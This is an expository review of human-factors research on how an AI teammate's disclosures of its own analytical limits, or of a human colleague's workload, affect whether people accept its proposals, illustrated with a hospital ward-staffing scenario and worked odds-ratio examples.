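# Disclosing an AI's limits and disclosing a teammate's workload: effects on compliance

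## What an AI teammate can disclose, and what counts as compliance

An AI teammate is a program or robot that works with people on a shared task and has some freedom in how it does its part. Many of these systems propose an action and carry it out only if a person approves. This is the fifth step on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-step scale of automation. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reproduce the scale and argue that even the most capable agents should leave the final decision to people.

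Someone has to choose which part of an AI's computation to show the person making the decision. Suppose software on a hospital ward proposes moving a nurse from one bay to another for the afternoon, and the ward manager must approve the move. The screen can show the proposal alone. It can also disclose that the forecast behind the proposal leaves out patients who will arrive from the emergency department, or that the nurse already has more patients than anyone else on the shift. The manager may react differently to a disclosure about the software's limits than to one about the nurse's workload.

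The note about the forecast is a *limitation disclosure*, in which the AI states what its analysis cannot do or did not take into account. The note about the nurse is a *human-state disclosure*, in which the AI states what it believes about a person's condition, here mainly workload. The ward manager is the *decider*, and the nurse is a *colleague*, a human teammate whom the proposal affects but who does not decide on it. *How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot* describes one exploratory experiment that varied both disclosures together. Most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from older military research on robots.

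### Transparency about the robot and about the human

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) divides transparency into two kinds. *Robot-to-human transparency* covers what a system should convey about itself and its view of the world, and *robot-of-human transparency* covers what it should convey about its awareness of the people it works with. Joseph Lyons, a researcher at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, thought his field used the term too narrowly. Earlier studies had taken it to mean an explanation of why a machine behaved oddly or a figure for how reliable it was. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so designers can use it to identify what a system could disclose, but not to predict how people will respond.

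Lyons splits robot-to-human transparency into four "models", or bodies of information that the user needs. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and its general rules of conduct, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model covers the robot's current task and goal, its progress towards that goal, its capabilities in the present context and its errors. His running example is a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An observer who knows that the robot has reached the stage of checking victims for signs of life will leave it alone, but to one who believes it is returning to base, the hovering looks like a fault.

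The analytical model describes how the robot reaches its decisions. Lyons imagines a robot that combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to work out where emergencies are. A user who knows this, and also knows that someone has compromised the ground sensors, can control the robot manually for a while. The environment model, the last of the four, describes the robot's understanding of terrain, weather, danger and time pressure.

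Lyons places a machine's limits in more than one part of this scheme. He puts a warning that the search robot's sensors may detect signs of life poorly in mountains under the task model, since it concerns capability in a given context. Fighting in an area may also force a robot to fly higher, where its sensors work less well, and he puts that warning under the environment model. The analytical model covers only the method of analysis. "Analytical limits" are therefore only some of a machine's limits. They include a forecast's omission of emergency admissions, but not a sensor's poor performance in mountains, which a user could miss even after learning every step of the robot's reasoning. An experiment that varies only what the AI reveals about its analysis thus tests one kind of limitation disclosure, and its result may not hold for warnings about sensors or weather.

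In the mountain example, Lyons also expects the warning about the robot's limits to let the user choose whether to switch to another machine, send a human search party, or let the robot continue, knowing it may miss people. Nothing in the scheme implies that a person who learns of a limit should refuse.

Robot-of-human transparency has two models. In the teamwork model, the robot conveys who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy it currently has. The human-state model concerns people's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. A robot that detects that its user is overloaded might recommend increasing its own autonomy while the user recovers and deals with the most important tasks. If it detects frustration or fear, it might ask whether the user needs help. If it detects fatigue, it might raise an alert, or even take control where safety is at stake.

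In all of these examples, the tired or overloaded person is the one working with the robot and receiving the message. In the ward case, the software tells the manager about somebody else. Lyons's definition includes this, since it covers human teammates in general, but he does not work through an example. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, comes closer. Its list of what a human-AI team needs to make visible includes the relative states of human and machine, and the effect of ongoing tasks on the states of other team members.

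Disclosing that workload is high can support a proposal or undermine it, depending on whose workload it is and whether the proposal would add to it. An overloaded user has a reason to accept when Lyons's robot offers to take over some work, but an overloaded nurse has a reason to refuse when software proposes to assign the nurse more.

An AI teammate can also disclose information at different times. Lyons names two opportunities for making a system transparent, training and the interface, and a user can learn about a standing limit through either. The National Academies distinguish *display transparency*, which shows what the AI is doing in real time, from *explainability*, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation afterward. They expect people under time pressure to rely mostly on the display because they are too busy to attend to long explanations. A disclosure that accompanies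 a proposal falls between the two, because it gives reasons for a proposal the AI has already worked out but arrives while the person deciding can still reject it.

### Levels of transparency, and good or bad news

Many experimenters have used a different scheme, in which transparency comes in levels. Jessie Chen and her co-workers at the US Army Research Laboratory based it on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, then projects what will happen next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sets out what an AI agent must show to give its operator this awareness of the agent. At level 1 the agent shows its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. At level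 2 it shows its reasoning and the constraints it considered. At level 3 it shows what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain these projections are.

The levels are numbered, but they do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues call them "simply different aspects" and point out that in Endsley's theory awareness accumulates from level to level, whereas transparency may not. An operator in a hurry might do well enough with only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, levels 1 and 3, without the reasoning. A later paper on the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the levels as independent.

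Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five studies that had varied transparency in three or four steps, and found that each step typically included everything from the step below plus something more. The added information differed from study to study. At the third step, one team added a statement of uncertainty, such as that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in an unknown way. Another added predicted outcomes, and a third added only the time at which the agent had received a report. Two studies that both compare "medium" with "high" transparency may therefore have tested quite different information. Within a single study of this design, participants at the higher step also have more to read, so the effect of the new kind of information mixes with the effect of the greater amount.

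The SAT model also splits limitation disclosure between levels. Chen and colleagues list limitations, including reliability and the likelihood of error, under level 3. But when they describe a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers, they put its report of what information it lacks under level 2, as part of its reasoning. They list history of past performance under both levels. The 2018 paper describes an experiment with the same robot in which the display showed the robot's understanding of its squad's current state. The experimenters counted this information about human state as level 1.

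A level does not indicate *valence*, which is whether the disclosed fact supports or weakens the proposal. The table sorts five notes that the ward software might show the manager, using the placements above.

| Note on the screen | Lyons's model | SAT level | News for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is less accurate at weekends, and today is Saturday | Task | 3 | Bad |
| The forecast leaves out emergency admissions | Analytical | 2 or 3 | Bad |
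| The forecast includes emergency admissions | Analytical | 2 | Good |
| The nurse has fewer patients than usual | Human-state | 1 | Good |
| The nurse has more patients than usual | Human-state | 1 | Bad |

The last two notes are the same in length, kind and level. If a manager accepts the move after reading one and rejects it after reading the other, the difference must come from the facts in the notes, not the amount of transparency. The useful comparison is therefore between a good fact and a bad fact of the same kind. An experiment that compares disclosing a colleague's overload with disclosing nothing changes both the amount of information and its valence.

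Chen and colleagues warn against expecting trust to rise with transparency, since a person who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They hope for trust that matches the system's actual reliability, which they call calibrated trust. This implies that the content of a disclosure matters as well as its quantity, although the level numbers don't reflect content.

The valence of a fact can depend on what the decider already knows. "This estimate uses ground sensors" is neutral for most users but bad news for one who has heard that the sensors are compromised. Valence also differs from framing, which changes only the wording of a fact, as when a 90% chance of success is described as a 10% chance of failure. Chen and colleagues cite the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people choose differently when the same odds are presented as a chance of loss instead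 of a chance of success. But a nurse with time to spare and a nurse with too many patients are in different situations, so a decider has good reason to respond to them differently.

### Compliance, reliance and three kinds of trust

The terms for how the decider responds come from research on alarms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system, *compliance* and *reliance*. For example, if a cockpit light warns of carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail, a pilot complies by acting when the light comes on and relies on it by doing nothing about ice when the light is off. Either response can change without the other. After a run of false alarms, a pilot may ignore the light when it comes on but still feel safe when it is off, whereas one missed case of ice gives her a reason to check for herself when the light is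 off.

Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, connect compliance and reliance to trust. Earlier research had suggested that false alarms and misses change people's dependence on a system through two separate processes. They hypothesize that these are trust in signals and trust in the absence of signals. If so, a single question such as "how much do you trust the system?" combines two attitudes that govern different behaviour.

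Chen and colleagues adapted the terms from alarms to proposals. For them, compliance is whether the operator adopts the agent's suggestion or plan, while reliance depends on how many sources the operator consults. Someone who consults only the agent but seldom carries out its suggestions has high reliance and low compliance. Their definition of compliance is a natural extension, so the word here covers both accepting a proposal and acting on an alert. Their definition of reliance gives the word a new meaning, so it is safer to keep Meyer's, which is leaving things alone because the AI has raised no alert. Many authors, including Lyons, also use "reliance" loosely for any use of a machine, so readers have to check what a study's participants did to know which meaning applies.

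Under these definitions, the ward manager's decision is a matter of compliance, because the software has made a proposal and she accepts or rejects it. If it had proposed nothing and she had left the staffing as it was for that reason, she would have been relying on it. Compliance counts only acceptances. Whether she was right to accept is a question of *appropriate compliance*.

Trust, unlike compliance, is an attitude rather than an act. Researchers commonly divide trust in automation into three kinds. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general readiness to trust technology before using a particular system, and it varies with age and other personal traits. *Signal trust* is trust in the AI's message, based on how reliable the AI seems and the reasoning it gives. It is also called learned trust because it grows with experience of the system. *Situational trust* is a person's willingness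 to follow the AI, which varies with perceived risk, time and workload.

A manager may like new software in general, distrust a particular forecast because it was wrong twice last week, and still accept its proposal because the ward is quiet and a mistake would do little harm. On a day when a mistake could leave a very sick patient unattended, she might refuse a proposal from a forecast she trusts. An experimenter who finds a drop in acceptance therefore can't assume that trust has dropped too, and has to measure the two separately.

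One reasonable hypothesis is that disclosures about the forecast affect signal trust and disclosures about the nurse affect situational trust. This does not follow from the definitions, however, because a manager who sees the software propose more work for an overloaded nurse could also conclude that the software is not very good.

Chancey and Handley propose that trust can mediate the effect of a system's reliability on behaviour only if the operator faces a salient choice and takes some risk by relying on the system. In laboratory studies where participants lose nothing by accepting a bad proposal, their answers to a trust questionnaire may therefore have little to do with what they choose.

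### Reading an odds ratio

Because a decider either accepts or rejects, experiments on compliance often report their results as *odds ratios*. The odds of acceptance are the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting, or *p* / (1 − *p*) for an acceptance rate *p*. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference.

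Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers accept 30% of proposals when the screen shows that a nurse is overloaded, and that the odds ratio for a screen without this information is 8. The odds of acceptance with the overload report are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of about 3.43 without the report. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the acceptance rate without the report is 3.43 / 4.43, or about 77%.

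That is a large difference, but the acceptance rate is about 2.6 times as high, not eight times. The gap in percentage points also depends heavily on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 8 corresponds to a rise from 5% to about 30%, or 25 points, but from 90% it corresponds to a rise to about 99%, or only 9 points. If the conditions are swapped, the same result has an odds ratio of 1/8, or 0.125. Anyone who wants to know how many people changed their decision also needs the acceptance rate in at least one of the conditions.

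## Disclosing the AI's own limits

A limitation disclosure, such as the ward software's note about emergency admissions, is easy to confuse with several other messages. They look much the same on a screen, and researchers often study them under the same heading, but they give the person making the decision different information to act on.

### What counts as stating a limit

A *confidence score* gives the probability that a particular proposal is right. A *general reliability figure* gives the share of all the AI's proposals that are right. An *explanation of reasoning* shows what went into a proposal, but the person deciding has to notice what is missing. An *admission after an error* comes after the decision has taken effect, so it can influence only later decisions.

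Confidence scores are the easiest to confuse with stated limits. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) point out that a score is only an output of the model's own calculations and doesn't show why the model might be wrong. In a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, the score is the average of the trees' estimates. If the ward forecast never had data on emergency admissions, none of its trees can account for them, so it may report 95% confidence in a proposal that is already useless because the emergency department is crowded.

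A statement such as "I am 60% sure" is harder to classify, but it is a confidence score in words, so it falls outside the definition. It gives the ward manager a reason to be careful with this proposal, but she doesn't learn from it what to be careful about. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) similarly distinguish confidence from a warning about fog. The fog warning is a limitation disclosure, since it casts doubt on one input to the analysis without giving a probability that the advice is right.

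"I did not check the warehouse" clearly meets the definition, and a robot makes an admission of this kind in the experiment that varied both disclosures. The sentence contains no probability, and whether it counts against the proposal depends on the listener. A decider who walked through the warehouse an hour ago can fill the gap herself and has no new reason to doubt the proposal, but for someone who has no way of finding out, the admission is only a reason for doubt.

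The hardest statement to classify is "I am often wrong on cases like this". It counts as a stated limit because it identifies a class of cases that the analysis handles badly, although it gives no reason. But the decider has to know which cases are "like this". If the AI attaches the statement to some proposals without ever describing the class, she has little more than a low confidence score.

To see why the differences matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that the ward software makes 100 proposals and 80 of them are good. A manager who knows only this overall rate can discount every proposal equally. If 80% is good enough for her, she accepts all 100 and is right 80 times.

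Now suppose the software also displays a warning that it is often wrong on Saturdays. Only 6 of its 20 Saturday proposals are good, against 74 of the other 80. If the manager rejects every Saturday proposal and accepts the rest, she decides correctly 88 times out of 100. Suppose instead the warning is that the software doesn't account for emergency admissions, and that these explain all 20 bad proposals. She can get all 100 decisions right by phoning the emergency department before each one, but that takes 100 calls.

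She accepts 80 proposals under either disclosure, so her compliance rate is the same, but she makes 12 mistakes with one and none with the other. A manager with no time to phone might reject every proposal after reading about the omission, and would be right only 20 times.

### An AI that reports where it goes wrong

Behzad and colleagues tested a disclosure close to "I am often wrong on cases like this". They asked 272 people in the United States to judge whether a person earned more or less than $80,000 a year from a short table of facts such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI helper, a random forest that was right 80% of the time. Of these four groups, one saw only the predictions, one was also told the AI's accuracy at the start, and one saw a confidence score with each prediction.

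The last group worked with what the researchers call a self-assessing AI. To build it, the researchers trained a second model, a single decision tree, to predict from a person's details whether the first model's prediction for that person would be correct. The tree sorted people into clusters, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant cluster. A typical display listed 80% accuracy overall and 82.5% for similar individuals. The researchers had considered showing the path through the tree, which would have indicated why the AI might err, but they thought it would overwhelm people. Participants therefore saw an accuracy figure for the cluster, but no description of the cluster or of the AI's weakness. The tree's own predictions were only 66% accurate.

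After 10 practice cases, each participant made 40 decisions for a bonus and learned after each one whether it was correct. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40. The researchers chose the cases so that about half of the wrong predictions came with a confidence figure below 80%, which was a fair warning. The rest came with a misleadingly high figure, and the researchers call the AI overconfident in those cases.

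The coefficients give compliance as log odds relative to the group that saw bare predictions. Raising *e* to a coefficient converts it to an odds ratio, so the 0.803 for correct advice from the self-assessing AI becomes about 2.23. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| AI's prediction | Told "80% accurate" | Confidence score | Accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
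| All predictions | 1.31* | 1.36* | 1.31* |
| Correct | 1.32* | 2.06* | 2.23* |
| Wrong (all) | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 1.31 | 2.79* | 1.88* |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 1.38 | 0.61* | 0.55* |

The figures seem to have made no difference in the row for all wrong predictions because that row averages two opposite effects. People followed a wrong prediction less when the figure beside it was low and more when it was high. The general figure of 80% raised compliance by about the same amount across cases, as expected, since it doesn't distinguish one case from another, but the increase for wrong advice was not statistically significant.

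The coefficients also give approximate acceptance rates, if the training score counts correct practice answers out of ten. A 37-year-old participant (the average age) who got eight practice cases right would accept about 93% of correct predictions shown alone, and about 97% of those shown with the AI's accuracy for similar people. Showing this accuracy would lower the participant's acceptance of wrong predictions from about 61% to 47% when the figure was low, and raise it from about 85% to 91% when the figure was high.

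By this calculation, the group that saw predictions without confidence figures accepted far more of the overconfident errors than of the others (85% against 61%). The wrong answers to which the model gave high confidence probably looked plausible to people too. If so, the AI's account of its limits was wrong in the cases where participants most needed it.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that the self-assessing AI helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence scores did, but the differences between those two groups were not significant. People with confidence scores made 82.5% of their decisions correctly and people with the self-assessing AI 81.5%, compared with 78% for people working alone and 80% for the AI alone. The groups also did not differ in how much they agreed that "the AI knows its own limitations". Participants may have treated the accuracy figure as another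 confidence score, so the experiment is good evidence about case-by-case numbers but weak evidence about limits that an AI states in words.

### Confidence information compared with explanations

Other experiments have found confidence information less useful. Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. It compared the two on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and it adjusted for conditions such as rain along the route.

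In half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the aid gave to each consideration. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each consideration, which conditions the aid had included, and how much it had added or subtracted for them. Separately, 67 of the students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate.

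The fuller explanation raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 85% to 91% among students without confidence labels, and from 87% to 91% among those with them. It did not affect how often students rejected wrong recommendations, which was 72% to 73% of the time in every condition. Confidence information had no overall effect on any outcome.

The students responded to the labels. They rejected 74% of wrong recommendations labelled lower confidence but only 64% of those labelled higher confidence. In each block of 100 missions the aid made 25 errors, 20 with the lower label and 5 with the higher. Overall, students rejected about 18 of the 25 errors, or 72%, the same rate as without labels, because their extra caution about lower-confidence recommendations was offset by their extra trust in higher-confidence ones.

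Students also had little to gain from confidence labels unless they checked the advice further. Even advice marked 60% was right more often than not, so a student who rejected all of it would have done worse than one who accepted all of it. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots commonly made a rule of rejecting low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

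When the aid erred, it had overlooked a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. A limitation disclosure could name errors of this kind. With the fuller explanation, students could have found an overlooked condition by comparing the map with the graph, because its symbol appeared on the map but not above the matching bar. Yet they caught no more errors than before. No version of the screen stated that the score left out a condition such as rain, so the study can't show whether stating the omission would have worked better. An AI or its designer must also know of an omission to disclose it. That is easy for a forecast that never includes emergency admissions, but much harder for an aid that overlooks rain on one mission and wind on another.

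Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence figures. In one of their experiments, 56 students steered a simulated ship, using an aid that recommended turns to avoid collisions. Those who saw the aid's confidence, which was between 65% and 80%, followed 75.3% of the recommended turns, and those who didn't followed 72.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

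In their other experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account, along with safety and efficiency, which is closer to the reverse of disclosing a limit. The rules favour turning right, so advice to turn left can look like a mistake. Students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85%. This suggests that people care whether an analysis covers the consideration they have in mind. But this compares two separate studies, and the aid changed along with the instructions.

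Explanations seem to help most when people have reason to doubt the AI. In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) at Shenzhen University gave 54 people an income task similar to the one above. Each participant made 20 decisions with an AI that was right 60% of the time, 20 at 75% and 20 at 90%. One group saw only the AI's prediction. Another also saw the two features that mattered most to the prediction, such as the share of people with the same education who earned more than $50,000. A third group saw these features and a confidence score.

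At 75% and 90% reliability, the extra information made no significant difference to compliance. At 60%, both groups with explanations complied more than the group without, entirely because they accepted more correct predictions. Adding a confidence score to the explanation had no detectable effect. People who saw all the information took longer to reject wrong predictions but didn't reject more of them. With only about 18 people in a group and 8 wrong predictions at the lowest reliability, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on compliance with wrong predictions.

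Gegoff and colleagues, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found a similar pattern with uninhabited vehicles. Their participants knew the aid's reliability in advance. With a moderate explanation, people accepted fewer correct recommendations from a less reliable aid than from a more reliable one. With a fuller explanation, the gap disappeared. A general reliability figure can lead people to reject good advice along with bad, and an explanation lets them accept some of the good advice they would otherwise reject. However, none of these explanations stated a limit, so the increases in compliance don't show how people would respond if an aid disclosed that it had left something out.

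### Choosing which error rate to disclose

Some truthful ways of stating an AI's error rate are much easier to act on than others. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) distinguishes two properties of such figures. *Granularity* is how specific a figure is to particular conditions. *Directness* is whether a person can act on it without combining it with other information.

They illustrate directness with an airport scanner. The scanner raises an alarm for 95% of real threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags, and 1% of bags contain a threat. The probability that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

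(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

Of every 100 alarms, 84 are false. "I miss 5% of threats" and "most of my alarms are false" are both true of the same machine, but an officer learns what to expect when the alarm sounds only from the second.

In their experiment, 60 students kept a drifting circle centred on one display while a detector searched drone photographs for people. To check the photographs, students had to switch displays, and they lost points on the circle task when they did. All of them used both a less reliable and a more reliable detector. One group saw the detector's overall success rate, which was 74% for the less reliable detector and 90% for the more reliable one. Another saw the probability that an alert was real (54% or 78%) and the probability that there was no threat when the detector stayed silent (92% or 97%). The third saw how often the detector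 caught real threats (87% or 93%) and how often it correctly stayed silent when there was none (69% or 89%).

With the less reliable detector, people who knew what silence meant relied on it most, leaving 84% of silent trials unchecked, close to the 92% that were safe. Those who knew the overall success rate left 47% unchecked, and those who knew the detector's catch rate left 38%. The catch-rate group also had the lowest total scores, because they kept leaving the tracking task to look for threats that weren't there.

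Compliance did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew that only 54% of alerts were real acted on 18% of them without checking the photographs, against 32% and 33% in the other groups, which suggests more caution but doesn't establish it. Du and colleagues counted only these unchecked reports as compliance. A disclosure that prompts people to check will therefore appear to lower compliance even when they end up doing what the AI proposed. The study compared kinds of disclosure but had no group without any figures, so it can't show that any of them is better than no disclosure.

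Warning people about false alarms can also protect their trust in a system. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detection task in which a high rate of false alarms reduced trust among people who hadn't been warned. The paper recommends telling users how many false alarms to expect, to increase trust and make reliance more appropriate. A plausible reason is that people who expect false alarms don't take each one as a sign that the system is broken.

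### Language-model assistants

The systems above did not state their limits in ordinary sentences. Assistants built on large language models can, but by default they often don't. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people read an unhedged statement as confident, and the human raters whose preferences help train these models often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

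*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports in its survey of earlier work that people usually depend less on a language model when it expresses uncertainty and more when it gives explanations. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), the effect of uncertainty cues depended on whether they were attached to individual tokens (words or parts of words), to relations within the answer or to the whole answer. Token-level cues made people agree with the AI more. Relation-level cues left agreement unchanged but led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. People may therefore have relied on the detailed cues instead of checking the answer, which the cues should encourage.

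In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied verbal statements of specific limits. They randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only a generic disclaimer like those chatbots now carry. The other four read a series of cards on particular risks of language models. The cards covered these risks either in general or in health use, with or without an explanation of how the models produce them. Everyone then watched the same five scripted health conversations with a chatbot.

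Compared with the generic disclaimer, the cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and health-specific cards reduced it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to depend on a language model. They raised that confidence only among people who already understood AI better, and lowered it among people who dislike analytical thinking. The cards also shifted preferences between language models and web search for medical questions and help with impairments, but people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

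This is some evidence that people apply a stated limit to the uses it concerns. But the cards came from the researchers, not the assistant, and the participants rated their trust without accepting or rejecting anything. None of these language-model experiments had an assistant disclose something its own proposal left out before someone decided whether to accept the proposal.

A limit in one area may also affect how people treat the assistant in others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated assistant, whose accuracy varied by task, for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. People who ended one task rating the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher began the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs about half as fast as they would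 have under Bayes' rule.

Those participants learned from watching the assistant succeed or fail, and nobody told them its limits. If stated limits have the same effect, users of an assistant that says it is poor at travel planning will also accept its grammar suggestions less often, and good grammar suggestions will raise acceptance again only slowly.

### When a stated limit changes compliance

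Compliance should fall when the limit clearly applies to the current proposal and the decider has no practical way to compensate for it. Low figures had this effect in Behzad and colleagues' income task. The fall is useful if the warning helps the decider reject bad proposals, but in the vehicle study, students also accepted fewer correct recommendations when confidence was low (87% against 91%). A warning that applies equally to every proposal doesn't help the decider choose between them. It should change decisions only if it lowers the expected accuracy below what the decider will accept.

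A disclosure can raise compliance when it confines the AI's weakness to certain cases, because the remaining cases then look safer. The large increase in acceptance of correct income predictions fits this account. Admitting a limit might also raise compliance by making the AI seem honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a school student's exploratory survey of 52 people, reports that some respondents took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and became more confident in the information. That is weak evidence, and the survey found no reliable effect of where the disclaimer appeared. *The burden of disclosure* provides better evidence, from six experiments on human advisers, that people can trust advice less yet comply with it more when the adviser reveals a conflict of interest. This finding may not carry over to an AI's analytical limits, because a conflict of interest gives an adviser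 a motive to mislead, whereas an unchecked warehouse does not.

Naming a specific omission could instead lead people to comply mainly with the proposals that pass a check. For this to happen, the person deciding must understand what is missing, be able to find it out in time, and think it worth the effort. Du and colleagues showed that people shift their attention when given a figure that directly indicates where it is needed, but their figures were probabilities rather than named omissions. To test a disclosure such as "I did not check the warehouse", an experimenter would have to let participants look in the warehouse, record who looked, and count acceptances separately for cases where the stock was there and cases where it wasn't. The overall acceptance rate might hardly change even if people accepted the proposal in the first case and rejected it in the second.

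## Disclosing the workload of a human teammate

A colleague's workload is harder for a decider to check than whether the AI missed something like a warehouse, which she can go and look at herself. Workload has to be estimated, and asking the worker, using a questionnaire and tracking eye movements may each give a different result. Anyone who receives a human-state disclosure therefore has to judge both whether the estimate is right and what it means for the proposal.

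### Whose workload, and who hears about it

Studies of machines that respond to human workload cover three situations. The AI may tell the decider about her own workload, as when the ward software tells the manager that she has eleven open requests and offers to draft the discharge letters. It may tell her about a colleague's workload, as in the note about the nurse with too many patients. Or it may use *silent adaptation*, in which it detects that someone is busy and changes its own behaviour without disclosing the reason, for instance by holding back routine notifications for half an hour.

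News that someone is overloaded may or may not support a proposal, depending on whether the proposal would add to that person's work. This applies whether the overloaded person is a colleague or the person making the decision.

| Message to the ward manager | Effect on the overloaded person | News for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| You are overloaded. Let me draft the discharge letters. | Less work | Good |
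| You are overloaded. Please check these 20 discharge letters. | More work | Bad |
| The nurse in bay 2 is overloaded. Move two of her patients to bay 3. | Less work | Good |
| The nurse in bay 2 is overloaded. Send her to cover bay 3 as well. | More work | Bad |

Managers might accept the offer to draft letters but refuse to send the nurse to a second bay. That wouldn't show that people care more about a colleague's workload than their own, because the two proposals also have opposite effects on the overloaded person.

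Telling the manager about her own workload differs from telling her about a nurse's, even when the effect is the same. She knows how busy she is, so she can dismiss a wrong claim about herself at once and may learn nothing from a correct one, but she may know very little about a nurse two bays away. If she wrongly refuses help, she does the extra work herself, but if she wrongly approves extra work for the nurse, the nurse does it. Being told that she is overloaded, unlike being told that the nurse is, also gives the manager a reason to doubt that she can examine the proposal carefully, and so perhaps to leave the matter to the software.

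Messages about the decider's own workload are hard to study because they tend to appear when she is busy. A busy person may accept a proposal without examining it, or ignore it without reading it. To measure the message's effect, an experimenter has to keep the actual workload the same and vary only whether the person gets the message.

### How a machine estimates workload

The simplest method is to count tasks. Ward software can count patients per nurse without any instruments, although four very ill patients may be more work than eight stable ones. A task model refines the count by scoring how much simultaneous tasks interfere with one another. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used a model called IMPRINT with a computer task resembling cockpit work. They scored all 192 combinations of subtasks in advance, so the software could look up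 a workload value at any moment without measuring the pilot. Such a model gives a novice and a veteran the same score for the same tasks.

Researchers can also measure workload by asking people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs up to 100, and researchers often take the unweighted average. Filling it in would interrupt the work, so people do it afterwards, which is too late for a message that accompanies a proposal. Vogl and colleagues also asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds. People can give this rating quickly enough during a task, but doing so adds to their workload, and the busiest people may be the ones who fail to answer.

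A third source is the body. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they respond much more strongly to light, so the software has to remove the effect of light first. Aygun, Fu and colleagues, in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, did this with a virtual-reality headset. They showed each person a black screen that brightened to white in 18 steps, and fitted a curve that predicts that person's pupil size at any brightness. During a task, the software subtracts the predicted size from the measured one, smooths the difference, squares it and smooths it again. Call the result *P*. From a five-minute practice task that became steadily harder, the researchers set a personal threshold:

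threshold = mean of *P* + 2 × standard deviation of *P*.

The software then checks the last 30 seconds and reports high workload if the largest value of *P* exceeds the threshold. One short peak is enough, although Aygun and colleagues describe workload as building up over a longer time than a single moment of urgency. Squaring also removes the sign of the difference, so a pupil much smaller than predicted raises *P* just as a much larger one does.

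These methods can give different results. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, the task model estimated a higher workload when pilots chose whether to use automation (24.7 and 26.0) than when the system chose for them (22.9 and 22.5). The pilots' own ratings during the task were slightly lower when they chose (5.0 and 5.2) than when the system did (5.4 and 5.5). Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only an illustration, but displaying the model's score would have shown a different pattern from displaying the pilots' ratings.

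Someone has to set a threshold before any of these numbers can count as "overloaded." A manager who reads only that a nurse is overloaded can't tell whether the nurse is one patient over the threshold or five, or who set it.

### What a wrong estimate does to the message

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a hospital's 100 nurses are overloaded. The software flags 80% of the overloaded nurses (16) and 20% of the others (also 16), so half of its flags are wrong. Of the 68 nurses it doesn't flag, 4 are overloaded, or about 6%.

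A nurse who receives a false note about her own workload can see that it is false. If false notes are frequent, her trust in the notes should fall and she will start to ignore them. A manager who receives the same note has to ask the nurse or go by the note. If the manager rejects extra work for every flagged nurse, she protects 16 nurses who need it and passes over 16 who have time to spare. Unless someone later tells her which notes were wrong, she cannot adjust her trust in them.

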